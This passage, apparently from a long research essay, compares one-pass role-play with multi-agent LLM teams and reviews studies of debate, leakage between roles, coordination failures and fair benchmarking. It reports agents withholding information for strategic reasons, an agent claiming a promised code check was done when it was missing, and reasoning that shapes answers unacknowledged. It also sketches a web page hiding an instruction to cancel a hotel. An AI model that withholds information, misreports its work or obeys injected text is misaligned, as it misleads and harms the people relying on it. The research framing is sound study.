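The study didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It is also more relevant to simulated populations than to a team of three experts, which doesn't need to cover the whole range of human personalities.

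### Newer models change their tone more than their answers

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested much newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Committees of two or three separate agents discussed 50 opinion questions, and each agent could read the others' initial answers and replies. At each turn, the program told the speaker to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

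These instructions greatly affected how much members said they agreed with each other. Depending on the committee, members strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But Qian found that each member's first and last answers were the same 92% to 97% of the time.

Qian didn't assign opinions to the members, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2024 studies. The members started with the answers the models gave on their own, so they resemble Taubenfeld and colleagues' default agent, whose opinion also hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would keep an assigned opinion that differs from its own. The initial answers also stayed in the context, which may have made members less likely to change them.

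In the two open-weight models whose answer probabilities Qian could read, an objection barely changed the probability of the answer a member already held. However, after an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier argument fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. A reader who saw only the hostile replies would probably expect many more changes of mind.

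### How can anyone tell whether knowledge has leaked?

Leakage may have contributed to the easy deals in Zhou and colleagues' scripts, but a transcript doesn't always reveal it.

Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tried several ways to detect leakage between roles inside one model. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote as both a proposer and a verifier, each with private notes and public speech. The verifier could read the proposer's notes in one version, while a mask hid them in another.

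Counting shared phrases wrongly indicated 84% leakage in the masked version, because both roles were working on the same problem and wrote the same equations. Planting nonsense in the notes failed to reveal leakage, because neither version repeated the nonsense, even when the verifier could read it. So a hotelier who never mentions 900 euros may still have been influenced by the number.

Lorup's solution was to replace the proposer's notes with notes from another example and keep everything else the same. The measure is

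Δ = ℓ(*T* | *X*′, *P*) − ℓ(*T* | *X*, *P*)

where *T* is the verifier's text, *P* is the proposer's public speech, *X* is the original notes and *X*′ is the replacement. The function ℓ is the average negative log probability per token, so a higher value means that the model finds the text less likely. If Δ is positive, the original notes made the verifier's text more likely. By this test, the notes had an influence in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it.

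The mask didn't stop all influence. In a larger test of three masked versions, which replaced the proposer's notes with others of the same length, the notes clearly affected the verifier's text in 24% to 39% of cases. The effect came through the proposer's public speech, which the model processes with the notes in context, so the internal states it stores can differ even when the words are identical. When Lorup also blocked this route, the effect disappeared. Separate agents that exchange only plain text don't have this route, because the receiving agent processes the words from scratch.

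### Does the discussion produce the answer?

Lorup measured how one role affected the next role's text. To find out whether the discussion affects the final answer, a researcher would have to alter one expert's turn, let the model continue, and compare the new answer with the original. I know of no such experiment on one-pass role-play, although one may exist.

The closest tests use ordinary chains of thought, which also have a single context but no characters. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. For each of 50 questions, it compared 100 answers with and without each hint. It reports that the reasoning affects the answers and that the models don't acknowledge this. If this carries over to role-play, changing an expert's turn could change the final answer without the model mentioning that expert.

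*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step of the reasoning and deletes all the later steps, because they could still contain the right values. The same procedure would work for a discussion. The travellers could change the budget expert's total from 950 to 850 euros, delete everything after it, and let the model finish the discussion several times. With a reasoning model, they would also have to remove the thinking that came before the discussion, because the model could take the original total from there.

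An unchanged answer wouldn't prove that the discussion had no effect, since the critic might have caught the error. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning, names the possible outcomes. If the final plan relied on 850 euros, the response would be "faithful incorrect". If the critic pointed out the error and restored 950, it would be a "self-correction". If 950 reappeared without explanation, it would be a "silent-correction", which RFEval counts as unfaithful. A silent correction would be the best evidence that the answer didn't come from the written discussion.

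Other researchers have changed the model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Societies of Thought*, Kim and colleagues strengthened a conversational feature and used a statistical model to divide its effect on accuracy into direct and indirect parts, both of which were significant. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) steered four models towards or away from particular personas in selected paragraphs of their reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. These experiments show that how a model reasons can affect its answers, but they don't test whether it uses a particular expert's argument.

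Separate agents provide more direct evidence that messages affect other agents' answers. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) found that wrong messages from the previous round can mislead agents that had reasoned correctly, and that hiding messages likely to be wrong improves the results. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three agents had false information. Other agents adopted its answer in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first and 24% to 62% when it spoke last. In Baltaji and colleagues' discussions, however, the first speaker had an outsized influence, so neither position is always more influential. Participants in one-pass role-play also speak in a fixed order, and changing that order would be an easy first test.

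### When does unfaithful role-play matter?

Whether the model keeps to its roles matters least when someone can check the answer. If four numbers combine to make 24, the solution is correct whether or not the maths expert stayed in character, though a discussion that contributed nothing to it still wasted tokens. A perfectly stable role could also make the answer worse, because a sceptic should drop an objection after hearing a good reply.

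Advice is different, because readers may treat several viewpoints as several pieces of evidence. If the budget expert, guide and critic all drift to the model's own preference for the palace, the travellers are getting only one opinion. They can check for this by asking the model in a new conversation without personas, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did. If its answer matches what all three personas ended up recommending, their agreement adds little evidence.

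If the discussion between roles didn't affect the decision, it is also a problem when people use it as an explanation. A manager who reads the transcript to find out why a plan passed review could correct an argument that made no difference.

Simulated people have to meet the strictest standard because their behaviour is the result the user wants. A company that asks a thousand simulated customers about a new product may get a precise estimate of the model's own opinion, and asking a thousand more wouldn't correct that error. In a rehearsed negotiation, separate contexts can keep each side's private information from the other, but the agents may still give in more easily than people would.

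## What do separate agents add, and how does their coordination fail?

A rehearsed negotiation needs separate contexts because each side has information the other shouldn't see. Most tasks people give to teams of agents don't involve such secrets, so other benefits have to justify the cost of separate agents. They can work at the same time, read more text between them than a single context can handle well, and have different tools, permissions or underlying models.

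A role-switching conversation can change the available tools from turn to turn, but separate agents can also limit which participants see a malicious instruction. Suppose the local guide reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to cancel the hotel. The guide can't change bookings, so nothing happens during that turn. But in a shared conversation, the page is still in the context when the model next writes as a participant who can change them. If the guide is a separate agent, the instruction reaches that participant only if the guide passes it on.

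### Reading more than one context can hold

Anthropic built its Research feature to get around the limits of a single context. The company described the feature in June 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes the description at length. A lead agent plans the search and starts three to five subagents, which read in parallel and send back condensed findings. In one test, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the task among subagents and the system found the answers, while a single agent searched sequentially and failed.

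A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research tests. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40% would become 76%. A language model graded the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Anthropic also reports that running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

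By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading more rather than from how the team was organised. But a single Opus 4 agent could not have read four times as much, because its context window held only 200,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5's window holds a million, so some questions that needed a team in 2025 would now fit in one context, though this helps only if the model can use such a long context well.

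Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and let subagents distract one another with updates. Anthropic dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the prompts. It found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that the design works less well when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, as they often do in programming.

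Newer models can benefit from subagents even on technical work at a computer. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts OpenAI's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in a mode that uses subagents. This 3.1-point gain cut failures by more than a quarter. If the subagents used more tokens, a single agent with a larger token budget might have closed some of the gap.

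### Which tasks gain from a team?

The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the published version of the study that supplied the definition of a single agent at the start. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
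- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also exchange messages directly.

This gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, all with the same prompts and tools. The table shows average success rates. Three of the figures for independent teams are approximate because I calculated them from rounded percentage changes.

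| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

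The decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The gain was large only in financial analysis, where one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effects on its operations. None had to wait for the others.

In PlanCraft, every step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its budget on messages about these three steps.

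Kim and colleagues aimed to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, but it isn't clear that they succeeded. The preprint says all the systems had matching reasoning budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. Yet its figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, and hybrid teams nearly five times as many. This may be because messages between agents weren't counted as reasoning. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft look even worse, and part of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

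They also tried teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Across 13 mixed teams, decentralised ones scored 2 percentage points higher on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and centralised ones scored 12.6 points lower. An exception was an all-Claude team whose score rose from 0.32 to 0.42 when a weaker Claude model replaced the lead and the strong subagents stayed.

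### Does a strong single agent make a team unnecessary?

According to Kim and colleagues, a single agent's success rate is the most reliable predictor of whether a team will help. When that rate exceeds about 45%, adding agents is unlikely to improve the result. They tested this rule on eight models and two task sets, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it was correct in 15 of 16 cases.

The rule makes sense, since a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than that figure makes it seem. Each of the 16 cases used only 20 tasks, so each success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The statistical model behind the rule has two terms for single-agent ability. The first measures how much higher systems score on tasks that a single agent already does well, and it passed the strictest check in the preprint. The rule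 itself depends on the second term, which measures how much less additional agents help on those tasks. Kim and colleagues describe that result as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect.

Office tasks don't fit the rule neatly, because decentralised teams gained a little there even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain with subagents is another apparent exception, at a much higher level of performance, though it may not contradict the rule, which is based on equal budgets. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Measuring a single agent's score first is still worthwhile, because it costs little and shows how much room is left for improvement.

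### How do errors spread?

The study estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on tokens in the records of each run. Compared with a single agent, teams amplified errors on this measure by a factor of 17.2 when independent, 7.8 when decentralised, 5.1 when hybrid and 4.4 when centralised. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. It could at most have roughly doubled, because single agents already failed on about half the tasks.

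Single agents left out something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 8.3% for centralised teams, where a lead agent combines the results, and 24.1% for teams of independent agents. Centralised teams also produced fewer contradictions. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. A second agent that checks the work can therefore catch errors, but adding channels between agents creates new ones.

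A model that reviews its own draft in one context might do some of this checking. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having a separate reviewer, because the lead agent both assigned and checked the work.

### A classification of team failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven popular frameworks for building agent teams, using more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators. Their resulting taxonomy, MAST, divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups. The shares below come from 1,642 recorded runs, mostly with models of the GPT-4o generation.

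| Group | Share of failures | Examples | Would one context remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and instructions | 44.2% | Ignoring the task or role, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | Mostly not |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | Some of them |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all | No |

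The last column is my own assessment. A participant can't withhold a fact that is already in the shared context, but the model can still overlook it, just as one agent can ignore another's message. A single agent can also misunderstand its task or declare it finished too soon. About two thirds of the failures are therefore in groups that merging the contexts would do little to fix. The shares cover only failures in teams, so we can't tell from them whether a single agent would have made fewer of these mistakes.

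The frameworks in MAST gave the agents a shared workspace and organiser. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that work for different people or organisations and keep private information. Some of the failures it describes have no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover this only if its request uses the right words. Listing every agent's abilities in a single context would remove this problem, but two companies may have good reasons not to share such a list.

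### Two copies of a model in a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, designed a task that separates the ability to solve a problem from the ability to solve it together. Each maze is a six-by-six grid. Two agents each receive a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move but can communicate in any way they like.

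The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the remaining distance from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a full one. Nearly all of them did worse when paired with a copy. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 still scored 0.88, but two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and two of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

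Some of the misunderstandings were basic. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent wrote positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. The Lisbon team could make a similar mistake if the guide reported hotel prices per night and the budget expert read them as the price of the whole stay.

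The condition in which one agent gets both half-maps shows fairly directly what a single context would change. That agent doesn't have to agree on coordinates with a partner, and most models handled the divided map well enough. The comparison is imperfect because the single agent could plan the whole route at once and then review it, while the pair had to agree on each step. A conversation in which one model switches between the two roles, with both maps in view and the same rule about agreement, would show how much of the gap comes from the separate contexts.

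In one-pass role-play, the model would write both explorers' lines with both maps in its context. This would remove the failure but also hide it, because the transcript might look like excellent communication without showing how the model communicates with an agent whose map it can't see. Zhou and colleagues' scripted negotiations similarly provided little evidence about real bargaining.

When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini worked together, they did much better if o3 spoke first, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 usually opened by listing every cell it could see and explaining its coordinates, while GPT-4.1-mini suggested a first move without any such system. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly imitated its vague style and no longer tried to map the whole maze.

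Davidson and colleagues turned this into a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening and a weaker one takes over. A single message from o3 improved the weaker pairs substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given them the solution. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had talked for a while helped less.

### Two programmers who can't see each other's code

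The maze is artificial, but programmers face a similar problem when they edit the same software in parallel. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features that are compatible but usually affect the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features.

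Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that added both features itself. The pairs did worse even though they could take more actions in total, since each agent was allowed up to 100. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent also brought another feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work at once. But if every feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The rest of the decline suggests that coordination became harder.

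The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs that could communicate did no better overall than pairs that couldn't. The messages did reduce conflicts in the merged code. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents were good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values both features depended on.

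The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

- In 42%, one agent had explained its work clearly, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One announced a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for example when a direct question got no answer.

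Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes a typical exchange. One agent warned the other that adding both the section header and its partner's code would cause a conflict. The second agent replied that it would add the complete section, including that code, and did so.

A single agent that makes both changes avoids much of this because its earlier edits are already in the files it is working on. The higher solo success rate is good evidence of that. A single agent can still break promises, though, by reporting work it hasn't done. If one model only wrote a conversation between two programmers, it could make both sound satisfied, and there would be no code to test that could reveal the failure.

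The separate copies of the code probably contributed as much to these failures as the separate contexts did, because an agent could not check whether its partner had written the promised lines. Two agents with separate contexts could still share one copy of the files, or merge their work and run the tests after every change. Khatua and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as pasting the exact interface into a message and checking that the parts fit before declaring the work finished. They found that better prompts alone helped only marginally.

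### When helping costs nothing

Misunderstandings can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as simple as they could. Ten agents running on the same model each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, which require four pieces each. A public directory shows who holds what. Asking and sending are free, a sender keeps its copy, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue.

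The best strategy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks.

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as the program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. Either the program sent all the requests and the agents only had to respond, or the program answered all the requests and the agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks. The figures are percentages of the best possible result.

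| Model | Normal | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer depended on other copies of itself for information, so it clearly understood how to complete the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting.

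Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information, and the agents often gave strategic reasons for doing so in the private reasoning they wrote before acting. I find this less convincing for o3-mini. Its agents answered 94.6% of requests in the normal version, and they did much worse when the program requested every missing piece on everyone's behalf in every round, so they may have struggled with the volume. Withholding is a much better explanation for GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45.4% of requests in the normal version.

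The study also found no clear relationship between general ability and cooperation, but eight models are too few to rule one out. It does show that a stronger model isn't automatically a better teammate. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the results of models that had trouble carrying out the tasks, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

If all 100 pieces were in one context, no agent would have to ask for anything, so the failure would disappear. A model role-playing the ten agents could still write them as helpful colleagues, but this wouldn't show how ten separate copies would behave. When the information isn't private, a simpler solution than merging the agents is to have a program keep it in a shared store that every agent can read. Like the automatic answers here, this means no agent depends on a colleague's willingness to reply.

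### Starting with one agent and splitting when needed

A system can switch between a single agent and a team as it works. Gao and colleagues, who found that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve, propose a hybrid that can pass a request from one to the other. Anthropic's research system starts with one agent, which decides how many subagents a question needs. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, so it makes sense to limit the number.

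In both the maze and programming studies, early agreement on terms and plans was associated with better coordination, and the results with o3's opening messages show that a good start can improve coordination. One agent should therefore define the shared terms before the others begin. Forked subagents would inherit these definitions, while fresh ones would need them in their instructions.

For the Lisbon trip, one agent could add up the costs and find the closed museum and the impossible dinner by itself. If the travellers then wanted to compare 40 hotels, it could write down what counts as the price, including the city tax and the number of nights, and divide the hotels among four helpers. The helpers could work at the same time without needing one another's results. The first agent would then check a few prices against the hotels' own pages before changing the plan.

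## How should the two be compared fairly?

A team of agents usually differs from a single model in several ways at once. It has roles, makes more calls, keeps separate contexts and uses more tokens, and any of these could explain a better answer. A fair experiment adds these differences one at a time.

### One change at a time

Researchers could test which arrangement corrects the most mistakes by running six versions on a large set of travel plans with known mistakes, like the Lisbon draft.

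| Version | Arrangement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain reasoning | The prompt lists the checks to make, without naming experts |
| 2 | One-pass role-play | Each check now belongs to a named expert, and the experts discuss the plan |
| 3 | Role-switching conversation | The software calls the model once for each turn |
| 4 | Same-model team, full visibility | Each expert has its own context, with every document and message |
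| 5 | Same-model team, private information | Each expert gets only some of the documents |
| 6 | Mixed-model team, full visibility | As in version 4, but at least one expert runs on another model |

Versions 1 and 2 need the same list of checks. If only the role-play prompt mentions opening hours, the experiment partly tests the effect of that reminder. Versions 2 and 3 should start with the same role descriptions and use the same order of speakers, so that the main difference is who ends each turn.

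Researchers can use version 4 to check the software. By the simulation proposition, separate agents that receive exactly the same text as the role-switching conversation should produce the same distribution of transcripts. If researchers run that case first, a difference larger than chance would point to a bug, such as a message that never arrived. They can then remove the other experts' instructions from each context and see whether the results change. They also have to treat thinking tokens consistently, since a shared conversation may carry over earlier reasoning that separate agents never see. They should test independent first answers in a separate variant of version 4, because answering independently changes what each agent has read.

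For version 6, each model also needs a test without the other, because comparing the mixed team with only one of them can make mixing look beneficial even when a team running only on the other model does better. On DROP, the mixed AFlow team in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* beat the team running only on GPT-4o-mini by 2.4 points but lost to the team running only on Claude 3.5 Haiku by 1.3.

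A vote among several plain answers belongs in the experiment too. Otherwise a team could win just because it had more attempts.

### Which comparisons already exist?

| Study | Plain | One pass | Turn by turn | Separate contexts | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* | Yes | Yes, with other roles | Yes | Yes, with selected text | Yes |
| Suzgun and Kalai | Yes | Yes, with other roles | No | Yes, with selected text | No |
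| Zhou and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, with full and with private information | No |
| Tran and Kiela | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the full question and selected messages | No |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, with full visibility | No |
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, with private information | Yes |

None of these studies ran the same roles both in one pass and turn by turn. Li's experiment with merged skills and Zhou and colleagues' experiment with scripts come closest, but both compare one pass only with separate calls that have separate contexts. The missing comparison matters to ordinary users, who can ask for role-play in any chat window but need software for the other arrangements.

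Even a study with the right conditions can change too many things at once. In the test by Li, Gu and colleagues, a difference between the group and the single agent could come from the agents' personalities, beliefs or expertise, or from the conversation itself.

### What should be equal?

Researchers can give each arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens, total tokens, money or time. Limiting thinking tokens helps test whether a team organises its reasoning better. But agents can also reason in their messages, so it is safer to count everything the model writes. Counting all tokens penalises arrangements that reread a lot of text, while a time limit favours agents that work in parallel.

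The figures from Bertalanič and Fortuna for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM-Hard show how much the choice can matter. In the last row, writing a token is assumed to cost five times as much as reading one, with no cache.

| Average per problem | Self-correction | Debate | Debate relative to self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 2,336 | 2,428 | 1.04 times |
| Tokens read | 3,060 | 15,812 | 5.2 times |
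| All tokens | 5,396 | 18,240 | 3.4 times |
| Cost, in units of one token read | 14,740 | 27,952 | 1.9 times |

By tokens written, this is already an equal-budget comparison. By total tokens, self-correction could run more than three times before it used as much as the debate. (It was more accurate here anyway.)

Which system scores higher can depend on whether the two are compared at equal token limits or at equal token use. In Tran and Kiela's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the ensemble of independent agents beat the single agent by 2.7 points, 71.9% to 69.2%. But by Google's count, the ensemble used 4,543 tokens and the single agent only 1,210. When the limit was 2,000, the ensemble used 1,426 tokens, roughly as many as the single agent had used with the higher limit, and scored 55.8%, more than 13 points below the single agent's 69.2%.

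Giving both arrangements the same token limit shows how well each performs when tokens are plentiful, while comparing them at the same number of tokens used shows how efficient each is. It is best to test several limits and plot accuracy against the tokens actually used. If the purpose is practical, researchers should choose money or time as the main measure before they see the results, and report the other measures too.

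### Budgets that the model didn't follow

Tran and Kiela set Gemini's token budget with an official parameter, which Google's documentation describes as a guide rather than a strict limit. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran as a single agent on MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, its reported usage averaged 1,687. It displayed only 251 words of reasoning, or about 359 tokens by Tran and Kiela's conversion. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it displayed about 354, roughly five fewer.

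It isn't clear which count is right. Tran and Kiela suggest that the reported figure may include reasoning that never appears in the text. If the visible text is only a summary, its length is a poor measure of how much the model reasoned.

At small budgets, by contrast, the teams used more tokens than requested. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the single agent used 84, the sequential team 281 and the debate 317. The two teams scored about 65% and the single agent 36.8%, but the teams used more than three times as many tokens. Gemini's documentation gives each model a minimum budget, so a team that splits 100 tokens among several calls may exceed the total because the minimum applies to each call. The extra tokens probably explain part of the teams' advantage at the smallest budget.

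Tran and Kiela conclude that comparing requested budgets is fairest, because the requested budget is the only quantity researchers can control directly. That is reasonable for closed models, but the reported use should appear next to every score. With open-weight models such as Qwen, researchers can set a strict limit and count use exactly.

### Wording that changed the scores

Tran and Kiela also paraphrased the MuSiQue questions in two ways. The light paraphrase replaced common phrases by rule, for example "When was" with "At what time was". The deep paraphrase used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the whole question while keeping its meaning and answer.

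With 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent scored 33.1% on the original questions, 32.6% on the light paraphrases and 35.8% on the deep ones. The sequential team scored 28.7%, 27.8% and 30.8%. Tran and Kiela take this as a sign that the model may have memorised the original questions, but memorisation should make the original wording easier than the paraphrases. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's rewriting made some awkward questions clearer.

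The single agent stayed ahead with every wording. But changing the wording could move a score by 2.7 points, about as much as the single agent's largest average lead over the best team. Researchers should therefore test every arrangement with the same set of several wordings.

### How many questions are enough?

If two systems answer the same questions, only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Let *n* be the number of questions, *b* the number that only the first system gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are

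*d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

*d* ± 1.96 × √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*)

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and only one of the two systems is right on 15% of them. If *d* is small, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.15/1,000) = 0.024, or about 2.4 percentage points. If the first system alone is right on 90 questions and the second alone on 60, the first leads by 3 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.4. A 2-point lead would be compatible with no difference. With only 100 questions, the margin grows to 7.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes almost 5,800 questions.

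Testing both systems on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. If each system answered its own 1,000 questions and got about 70% right, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be 4 percentage points.

Tran and Kiela tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and counted 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential team did. By the formula, the single agent leads by 4.4 points with a margin of 2.3, which is good evidence of a difference. Their printed intervals are much less trustworthy. The interval for one score of 22.6% runs from 22.9% to 23.5%, so it doesn't contain the score. An ordinary interval for 1,175 questions would extend about 2.4 points in each direction. The ties they based on these intervals are therefore unreliable too.

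Running the same questions several times doesn't replace using more questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran most of their tests three times on 100 questions, and their margins of error of about 5.6 points match what one would calculate for 300 different questions. Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but the result still depends on which 100 questions the researchers picked.

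### Measuring the discussion

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a group discussed anything. Four further measures help to locate a failure.

**Disagreement among first answers** is

*D* = pairs of participants with different answers ÷ all pairs

averaged over the questions. If two of three experts agree, one pair agrees and two don't, so *D* is 2/3. If *D* is much lower in one-pass role-play than among separate agents that haven't communicated, later speakers are probably copying earlier ones. With multiple-choice questions, the researchers should also shuffle the options, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did, because models may agree just by favouring the same letter.

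**The right-to-wrong rate** is the share of right answers that participants abandon after reading the others. It needs a companion, the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers that they correct:

*W* = answers that changed from right to wrong ÷ answers that were right before

*R* = answers that changed from wrong to right ÷ answers that were wrong before

Suppose an exchange corrects a share *R* of wrong answers and makes a share *W* of right answers wrong. If *a* is the accuracy beforehand, the exchange changes it by (1 − *a*)*R* − *aW*, so it helps only if *a* is below *R*/(*R* + *W*). For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured *R* = 18.9% and *W* = 12.9%, which puts the break-even accuracy at 59.4%. The model got 57.3% right with a single answer, so an exchange at these rates would raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Bertalanič and Fortuna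 call the exchange constructive because *R* is larger than *W*, and they attribute the lack of improvement to the vote. But the exchange may have produced little improvement for the vote to undo.

**The share of lost right answers** is

*G* = questions on which someone was right but the group was wrong ÷ all questions

Bertalanič and Fortuna call this the oracle gap. The gap can include lucky guesses, so researchers should compare it with a baseline that combines the same number of plain answers by a vote. They should also calculate the gap from the first answers, because a participant may have dropped the right answer by the last round, and the gap would then miss that loss.

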